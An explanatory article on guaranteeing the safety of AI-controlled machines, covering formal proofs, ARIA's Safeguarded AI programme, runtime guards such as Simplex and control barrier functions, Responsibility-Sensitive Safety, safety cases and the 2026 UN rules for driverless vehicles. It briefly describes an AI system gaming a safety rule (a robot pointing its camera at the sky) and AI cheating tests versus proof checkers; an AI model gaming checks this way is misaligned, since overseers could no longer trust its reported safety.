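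Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a way to deal with this, developed by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and colleagues. They treat the network as a measuring instrument with a limited error. For the delivery robot, the developer would prove that it hits nobody as long as the network places every person within half a metre of their true position. Tests would then measure how often the error exceeds half a metre. If that happens at one crossing in 10,000, the proof can't support the target of one in a million. The result is a statistical bound, but the developer knows from the proof which error to measure. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. That task is easier to specify, because the drone has to recognise a ship rather than anyone who might step into a road.

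As the Tallinn incident showed, avoiding contact is also too narrow a goal. Some formal definitions of harm compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Under such a definition, the robot harmed the bus passengers if the bus would not have braked without it. To verify in advance that the robot will not cause this kind of harm, the developer would need a model of bus drivers and standing passengers. A specification that covers more kinds of harm therefore needs a larger world model.

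Developers often use a simpler substitute, such as "never go when the network detects a person within five metres". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works in normal situations can fail once a system is optimised to satisfy it. For example, a robot could satisfy this rule even with people nearby by pointing its camera at the sky.

### A verifier that can handle the system

The proof tools in the 2026 competition ran out of time on many transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a household robot that cleans, fetches things and moves safely around people, controlled by a model that processes both images and language. Such models usually have billions of parameters, and no existing tool comes close to proving that a robot controlled by one would meet the specification that no human comes to harm.

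The developer can reduce the task by dividing the system into parts and proving something about each, or by checking each output instead of the whole network. If the robot proposes to cross, the verifier only has to examine that crossing, however large the network is. This is close to using a guard, which can also work with a narrower specification.

Another approach is to look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The rule v²/(2a) ≤ d is a simple example. While the robot brakes at the full rate, the distance it needs to stop and the distance it has left shrink by the same amount, so the rule remains true until the robot stops. Anyone can check this in a few lines. For complicated machines, researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate, then verify that it has the required properties.

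Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if the machine can always reach a safe state before the guarantee expires. A robot on the pavement can do this by stopping. But stopping halfway across a road may be the most dangerous thing it can do, so the guarantee has to cover the whole crossing.

### The narrower examples

Dickson says that advocates mostly want to guarantee that complicated machines in the physical world never fail. Ammann says that certainty and a mere estimate are not the only options. Given a model, for example, one can prove that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. On this point, Dickson's objection applies to Tegmark's talk but not to the definition in the 2024 paper.

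Defenders also point to more limited applications. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A developer could prove that a synthesiser's software rejects every order containing a sequence on a fixed list without modelling the human body. But the same paper also proposes an AI that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson's criticism that nobody can model this precisely applies to that broader proposal, so it is not a caricature of the paper.

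In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim offers driverless cars as a practical example without claiming that proofs solve AI safety in general. Manheim relies on driving rules stated mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). A commenter on Manheim's piece objected that a car with working sensors could follow the rules and still crash because the road was more slippery than the car had estimated, its software misread the road layout, or an obstruction forced it off the road. The example shows that developers can specify a useful part of safe driving, but it has the same gap as the proof about stopping at the kerb.

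Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who receives a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as part of the quality of formal evidence. Tamper-evident hardware and inspections can help, but the buyer then has to trust them as well as the proof.

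### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research agency funded by the British government, has put £59 million into testing these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, launched the programme, which set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's outputs against a world model and a specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* mentions energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended uses. Nine teams began work on applications in safety-critical sectors in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

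ARIA then changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which had turned out to be wrong. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

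Software is a more promising place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe completely than a street is. In an earlier American defence programme, verified components withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA now wants to find out whether AI can make verification cheap enough for widely used software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay, describes projects that run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep raising their ambitions. By early December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight of these projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices.

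The results so far are mostly mathematical foundations, tools still in development, and models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing products with companies. ARIA's December 2026 account of the programme includes no machine in everyday use under the kind of guarantee first proposed. The existing physical projects continue, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so it isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible, but much of the planned test of them will not take place.

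### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to take so much expert work that few companies attempted them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification is still rare in production systems, but the effort required is falling quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used a fleet of AI agents to verify a system from its application software down to a chip design in five weeks, using only consumer subscriptions. Its author argues that at this speed proofs save labour, because they make it possible to use the large amounts of code that AI writes. The author, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that other people would get the same result.

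Work on established software is slower. The company Proofcraft (2026) verifies seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps applications separate from one another). In 2024, it finished proving that the code does what its specification requires on one common family of processors. A proof that applications cannot change data without permission followed in 2025, and a proof that they cannot read it without permission followed in August 2026. All three proofs depend on a published list of assumptions.

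Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so a developer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple argues that such a checker will be much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. Proofs that are easy to produce therefore help most with the third premise. They help less with neural networks, where much of the difficulty is the computing time needed to work through all the cases.

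The specification is harder to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of plain language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. "Stop for people in the road" might become "stop if the centre of a person's body is over the road". A checker would accept a correct proof that the robot follows that rule, but the robot could still run over the foot of someone stepping off the kerb. AI can help people find such errors by suggesting awkward cases, but someone has to decide what the rule should be. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine them.

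*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) illustrates the difference with the design of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and the shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. A simulation then gave favourable stress figures. Tan's procedure still referred them to an engineer instead of accepting them automatically, because there was too little evidence that a finer simulation would give the same answer.

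AI can also propose world models and search recordings for events that contradict them, and Ammann expects this to make proofs possible for more complicated physical systems. But someone has to collect the recordings first. When proofs are easy to produce, the robot's developer can verify the braking software again after every update, but it still takes a winter to find out how often the pavements are icier than the model allows.

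## Guards that check a decision before it takes effect

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a neural network can put a guard between the network and the machine it controls. The network proposes an action, and the guard, a simpler component that engineers can verify by ordinary means, either permits the action or replaces it. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for machines that use large language and vision models, which are too big for today's proof tools.

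The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the best-documented guards, supervises human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that such a guard works regardless of what produces the commands, so it could supervise a neural network in the same way. A larger network does not make the guard harder to verify, and engineers need not verify the guard again when they change the network.

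### Switching to a backup

The *Simplex architecture*, described in 1998, has an unproved controller, a verified backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. For the delivery robot approaching a kerb, the backup could apply the brakes. The monitor would check that the stopping distance v²/(2a) is no more than the distance d to the kerb, which is the rule from the earlier proof.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and its monitor checks ten times a second, it travels 0.15 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at about 0.71 metres from the kerb instead of 0.56.

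Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. In the traditional design, it never does. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which describes this limitation, proposes a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after it proposes a dangerous action. If the monitor returns control too readily, the machine may jerk as it switches back and forth between the two controllers.

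The backup usually needs its own proof, which limits it to simple manoeuvres. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In a simulated group of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

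### Control barrier functions

A *safety filter* corrects the proposed action only as much as necessary, instead of switching to full braking at the last moment. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is zero or positive as long as the machine is safe. The filter permits an action only if

ḣ ≥ −k·h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. The margin h can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, allow a more general function of h in place of k·h, as long as it increases with h and is zero when h is zero.

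For the robot, a suitable margin is the distance left over after stopping, h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the robot's acceleration, with braking as a negative number, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1).

With v = 1.5 metres per second, a = 2 metres per second squared and k = 1 per second, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the kerb | Margin h | What the filter permits |
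|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.44 m | Accelerating by up to 1.25 m/s² |
| 2.06 m | 1.5 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 1.5 m | 0.94 m | Braking by at least 0.75 m/s² |
| 0.56 m | 0 | Braking by the full 2 m/s² |

If the network proposes holding speed when the robot is 1.5 metres from the kerb, the filter changes this to braking at 0.75, the closest permitted action. If the network proposes braking at 1, the filter leaves the command unchanged. With a larger k, the filter intervenes later but brakes harder. With k = 5, it would let the robot hold its speed until it was 0.86 metres from the kerb.

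The choice of h matters because real brakes have limits. With the simpler margin h = d, a robot one centimetre from the kerb would count as safe at any speed. If h includes the stopping distance, the filter never requires more braking than the robot can produce, as long as h starts at zero or above. The value of a still comes from the world model, so on ice the filter would brake too late, as the robot in the earlier proof did.

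### An F-16 with limits in the air

In September 2024, researchers tested a guard derived from this theory on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The guard had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, on one side of an imaginary wall, and between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. A human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break these limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights with 14 test points.

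The guard repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup the weight λ = e^(−βh). This weight is almost zero far from a limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft towards the imaginary wall, but the guard kept it flying alongside the wall.

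Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and on the right side of the wall, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the guard's model of the controls was simpler than the real controls. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. Near the height limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard, and the guard intervened earlier than necessary near the lower limit.

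The method succeeded at all 14 test points on a full-sized aircraft flown by someone trying to defeat it. With so few tests, we can only be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 19%, and that bound assumes the test points represent real use.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A guard for a car also needs assumptions about other drivers. Manheim relies on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS turns five common-sense principles into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

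For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by up to a_acc, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

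*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a_acc, b_min and b_max. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car covers 4.3 metres before it brakes and 26.2 metres while braking. The front car covers 12.1 metres while braking, so the gap must be at least 18.4 metres.

The proof considers the worst permitted behaviour, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes gently. The front car slows down faster, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The formula keeps the gap above zero at both moments. Whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car responds this way until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, so it never hits the front car, however many times this happens.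 *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines, to confirm the result for driving in a straight line.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or reverses. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 2.4 metres sooner, and the rear car could hit it at about 16 km/h. Raising b_max makes such crashes less likely but lengthens the gap that every rear car must keep. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat it as stationary and stay 30.5 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent normal traffic flow and that regulators should set the values. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 formalises assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

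Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. If everyone followed its rules and its assumptions held, there would be no crashes. But a car that follows the rules can still be hit. For example, a car with vehicles on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS is therefore a useful standard for assigning blame, but it doesn't guarantee that passengers won't be injured in a crash that another driver causes.

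Hasuo suggests using RSS as a Simplex guard, with the minimum gap as the monitor's test and braking as the backup. The network can then be as complicated as the developer likes. However, each of the many kinds of traffic situation needs its own rule and proof, and the network drives without a guard where no rule exists. The formulas also treat the positions and speeds of other cars as known, but a real guard has to get them from sensors that make mistakes.

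### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is an aviation standard for building guards. It was written with drones in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It lets a developer use runtime assurance in place of the usual evidence about a function's design when that evidence can't be produced, for instance because the function learns or the supplier won't release the source code.

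An F3269 guard has a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data before the other parts use it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the guard needs the same level of assurance that the unproved function would otherwise have needed. A guard on a function whose failure could be catastrophic therefore has to meet the strictest level, but it is much simpler than the function itself.

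The developer must also check that, in every condition in which the function is meant to operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or prohibit operation in those conditions. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it proposes an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the human pilot is a second backup.

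### How much testing a guard saves

Suppose the delivery robot has a guard that blocks "go" whenever a vehicle is within 97 metres, the distance calculated earlier for a seven-second crossing. If the guard stops 99% of the network's dangerous decisions, the network can make one dangerous decision in every 10,000 crossings and the robot will still meet its target of one in a million. By the rule of three, about 30,000 crossings without a dangerous decision are enough to show that the network's rate is this low, and a fleet the size of Starship's would complete them in six hours.

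The developer also needs evidence that the guard stops 99% of the network's dangerous decisions. By the formula behind the rule of three, the guard has to stop 299 of them without missing one. If such decisions occur once in 10,000 crossings, observing that many takes about 3 million crossings, as many as the developer would need without a guard.

Dividing the target differently between the network and the guard doesn't help. If the network errs only once in 100,000 crossings, the guard needs to stop only 90% of its errors, and 29 successes in a row are enough evidence that it does. But collecting 29 errors takes 2.9 million crossings.

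The developer can avoid this by staging dangerous decisions. On a test track, testers can bypass the network and send the guard a "go" command while a car approaches, and they could repeat this 299 times in a few days. The result applies only to the dangers the testers staged. The network's own errors may occur mostly in fog or at oddly shaped junctions, where the guard may also do worse.

Engineers might also prove that the guard never permits a dangerous crossing as long as its sensor detects every vehicle within 97 metres and no vehicle exceeds 50 km/h. Testers then only have to measure how often those conditions fail, which they can do at every crossing, whether or not the network errs. About 300 crossings where both conditions hold show that the conditions fail at fewer than one crossing in 100. That is enough to meet the target if the conditions fail no more often when the network errs.

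Both tests have to be right for the conclusion to hold. If each has 95% confidence, the combined confidence may be only 90%. Testing each at 97.5% brings the combined confidence back to 95% and requires about 37,000 crossings and 368 blocked decisions.

A proved guard also makes software updates easier. After changing the network, the developer can keep the proof and repeat only the 30,000 crossings, although the new version may err under different conditions than the old one.

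### Shared causes of failure

The calculation multiplies the network's error rate by the guard's, which is valid only if the guard works as well at the crossings where the network errs as it does elsewhere. If both use the same camera, glare can make the network miss an approaching car and hide that car from the guard. Suppose glare causes a tenth of the network's dangerous decisions in this way, and the guard stops none of these but 99% of the others. The robot then makes about 11 dangerous decisions per million crossings, 11 times the target. Even if the guard stopped all the others, the rate would still be ten times the target.

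Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that redundant sensing could support a target of one death in a billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. They multiply the error rates of separate sensing systems, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar, which assumes that the errors are independent. But 100,000 hours is far too short to show independence to that degree, so the developer needs other grounds for assuming it, such as the use of sensors that work on different physical principles.

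Designers normally don't let guards use the outputs of a machine-learning model, partly to keep the model's mistakes from spreading to them. This can make a guard cruder than necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the monitor can use those outputs while the formal guarantee still holds. Auto GCAS deals with a related danger by checking its inputs. If its navigation unit were wrong about which way was up, the guard could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a system it depends on has failed.

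Poor sensor data can make a guard ineffective even when the guard allows for it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of using a worst-case estimate of drone positions to keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. A filter that corrected each action proposed by a neural network did not measurably improve safety. Giving the network positions corrected with that estimate instead reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. The network had learned manoeuvres that take several steps, and the filter disrupted them because it looked only one step ahead. However, correcting the inputs leaves safety dependent on the network responding well, which a guard is supposed to avoid.

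### False interventions

If the robot's guard wrongly blocks 1% of safe crossings, a fleet that makes 125,000 crossings a day would stop needlessly about 1,250 times. If the network proposes a dangerous crossing once in 10,000, the guard would need to intervene only 12 or 13 times a day. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one are likely to ask for a less sensitive guard.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false pull-up to make pilots turn the system off. To find out when an intervention feels justified, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and begin the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. This led to a rule that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery that avoids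 the ground. Waiting this long suits an aircraft whose pilot normally pulls up in time, but it leaves little room for errors in the guard's model.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues report that filters with fixed settings are often too cautious when added to an already trained network. They instead train the network and the filter's settings together. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports a similar problem with drones in narrow mazes. Before any training, every flight without the filter hit a wall, while flights with it avoided the walls but never reached their goal. In one maze, a network trained without the filter stopped partway when researchers added the filter afterwards, while a network trained with it completed the route.

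### Machines that cannot simply stop

A guard needs a state in which the machine can safely remain. A car or a hovering drone can often stop. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its guard may make it fly in circles, and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. These states are safe only for a while. An aeroplane, for example, eventually runs out of fuel.

Sometimes the best fallback still causes damage. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose guard ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight may wreck the drone, but it prevents the drone from flying over a town. A software agent's guard is usually a limit on its permissions, and it can also cause damage if it stops the agent halfway through changing a database.

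Halfway through a seven-second road crossing, the delivery robot is 3.5 seconds from either kerb. A car that comes into view 60 metres away at 70 km/h reaches the robot in 3.1 seconds, so the robot can't get clear in time whether it continues, turns back or stops. The car will hit the robot unless the driver brakes or steers around it. The guard therefore has to make most of its checks before the robot leaves the kerb.

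## Safety cases and the rules for driverless vehicles

A test of the network, a proof about the guard and a log of faults in service each support only part of the claim that a driverless car is safe. Developers combine this evidence in a safety case. They state a claim, break it into smaller ones, and argue that their evidence supports each of them. A careful safety case also records reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Several governments now want them from makers of driverless vehicles.

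### A small safety case

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis works in one town at up to 50 km/h, and the developer claims that a taxi wrongly passes at most one stopped school bus in 1,000. The developer argues that this can happen only if the network reports the bus too late or the brakes are weaker than the guard assumes, and allows one failure in 2,000 for each cause.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
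|---|---|---|
| The network reports a stopped school bus from at least 30 m away, with at most one failure in 2,000 | 6,000 approaches without a failure: 5,700 in simulation and 300 on a track | Simulated warning lights may be easier to see than real ones |
| The brakes slow the taxi by at least 4 m/s², with at most one failure in 2,000 | 6,000 braking tests on the town's roads without a failure | Few of the tests took place on wet leaves |
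| If both of these hold, the guard stops the taxi before it reaches the bus | A proof | The guard might take longer than the assumed 0.3 seconds to respond |
| The developer will notice wrong passes after release | A procedure for reviewing the recording of every stopped bus | If the network misses a bus completely, nobody may look at the recording |

At 50 km/h, a taxi travels 4.2 metres before it brakes and another 24.1 metres while braking, so it can stop within 30 metres. By the rule of three, 6,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of one in 2,000 on the failure rate. The bounds for the two kinds of failure add up to one in 1,000, even if the same weather causes both. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the total has at least 90%.

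If a reviewer does not accept the simulation, only the 300 track tests remain, and they support a bound of just one in 100. The main claim then fails, although nobody has seen a taxi make a mistake. The developer can then show that the simulated lights look like real ones, run 5,700 more track tests, or keep the taxis off the road when school buses are running.

The developer can test the claim again by monitoring the taxis in service. If 100 taxis each meet two stopped buses every school day, the fleet has 1,000 such encounters in a five-day week. The developer should investigate every wrong pass, but one in a week is consistent with the claim. If the true rate were one in 1,000, four or more wrong passes would happen in only about 2% of weeks. The developer could therefore decide before release that four in a week will suspend the service until engineers find the cause.

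A safety case for the whole taxi needs similar claims about cyclists, roadworks, ambulances and much else, and an argument that the list leaves out nothing important. That argument is usually the weakest part, because no test can show that engineers have thought of everything. New designs also add hazards. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with cars controlled by a vision-language-action model, which accepts spoken or written instructions as well as camera images. A passenger's instruction can itself be dangerous, so the paper extends the usual hazard analysis to instructions and applies the result to SimLingo, an existing driving model. The paper starts from the premise that safety cases for autonomous systems take a lot of work to create and are hard to keep up to date.

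### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for judging the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Philip Koopman proposed it and did much of the writing. It has long lists of topics that the developer must consider, along with common mistakes, but it sets no maximum failure rate and no fixed set of tests. Some topics are mandatory. The developer may leave out others, but often has to record the reason. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the safety case, but may work for the same company.

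The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether a claim still holds. For the taxi, one indicator could be how often the network first detects a school bus when it is less than 30 metres away. The taxi may still stop in time if it is driving slowly, so the indicator can reveal a false claim long before anyone is hurt.

The York guidance known as AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It has six stages, and for each the developer fills in a template argument that becomes part of the larger safety case:

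1. Scoping: establish what the vehicle needs from the network. The taxi needs a report of every stopped school bus from at least 30 metres away.
2. Requirements: turn that need into something testable, including conditions such as rain, low sun and partly hidden lights.
3. Data: specify which situations the data must contain, check that it does, and keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
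4. Learning: train the network and record the reasons for choosing its design.
5. Verification: test it on data that its developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties.
6. Deployment: check that it still meets the requirements in the real vehicle, and log its errors.

The fifth stage guards against developers adjusting a network until it passes a particular test. But the method depends on the first stage. If the engineers forget that a school bus may stop on the opposite side of the road, a network can satisfy the other five stages and the taxi will still drive past children crossing from that side.

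### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, whose reactor example appeared earlier, set out the best-known objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overrate what they find. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A weak piece of evidence can also go unnoticed among hundreds of good ones in a long document.

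The strongest support for the objection comes from the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. However, Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident, so the inquiry is some evidence in favour of preparing safety cases carefully.

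Defenders of safety cases usually recommend independent review, but it seems to help only if reviewers have time to examine the evidence and lose nothing by rejecting it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the case without checking it properly. His inquiry was also independent and found the faults, but only after the accident and with far more time and authority.

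Another reply is to require counter-arguments, which engineers call *defeaters*. The developer must either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. Some evidence for this comes from a psychology study, *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), in which students evaluated research that supported or contradicted their own views. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but bias fell much more when they were asked to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The participants weren't engineers working to a release date, so the result may not apply to safety cases. A developer can also fill a safety case with objections that are easy to answer, so it would be better to have them written by someone whose job is to stop the release.

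Some researchers would attach a numerical confidence to every claim in a safety case and use these numbers to calculate confidence in the conclusion. The result depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a safety case has 20 claims that must all be true, and the assessor is 99% confident in 19 of them but only 20% confident in the last. The average is 95%, which hides the weak claim. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 17%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed published methods and showed that they can give implausible results. It also found little evidence that any would work reliably in practice. Numbers are most useful at the bottom of the argument, where a claim such as "one failure in 2,000" comes directly from tests.

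### The two UN rules of 2026

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, it adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving. In *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the lawyer Ben Gardner describes the regulation as the first internationally harmonised framework of its kind. It is No. 26 in a series under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Each country decides whether to put the regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

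UN Regulation No. 185 has closely related requirements but belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can take effect at the end of January 2027.

UNECE's working groups have also drafted a long guidance document that explains the requirements without adding new ones. It could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Authorities may therefore have to judge their first applications before the guidance is adopted.

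### A competent and careful driver

Under both rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance leaves it to manufacturers to explain what they mean by such a driver. They may combine several approaches, and authorities should not presume that any one of them is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

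One approach is to compare the automated car with a model driver with a fixed reaction time and braking rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A model driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian, so the automated car is not required to stop in time either. If the reaction time is set at 0.75 seconds, the model driver stops in 24.2 metres, so the automated car must also stop in time, and a collision counts against its manufacturer. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison, but leaves it to further research to determine which collisions a competent driver can prevent.

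A manufacturer can also describe good driving as a list of behaviours, such as slowing down near parked cars, and test for each one. Or it can compare crash rates, as Waymo does, although this requires a large fleet already on the road.

The specific driving requirements are just as general. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. The rule is less precise than a formal specification because it leaves the meaning of "cause" open. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers one mathematical definition, but the UN rules do not require manufacturers to use it.

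In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the draft United Nations rules for driverless vehicles include animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a later meeting, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

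### What a manufacturer must submit

The manufacturer first needs a *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk. The system has to cover the whole life of the vehicle, from development to use on the road, and undergo regular internal and external audits. A good system makes people more likely to report and repair faults. But an auditor can more easily check whether a procedure exists than whether it works.

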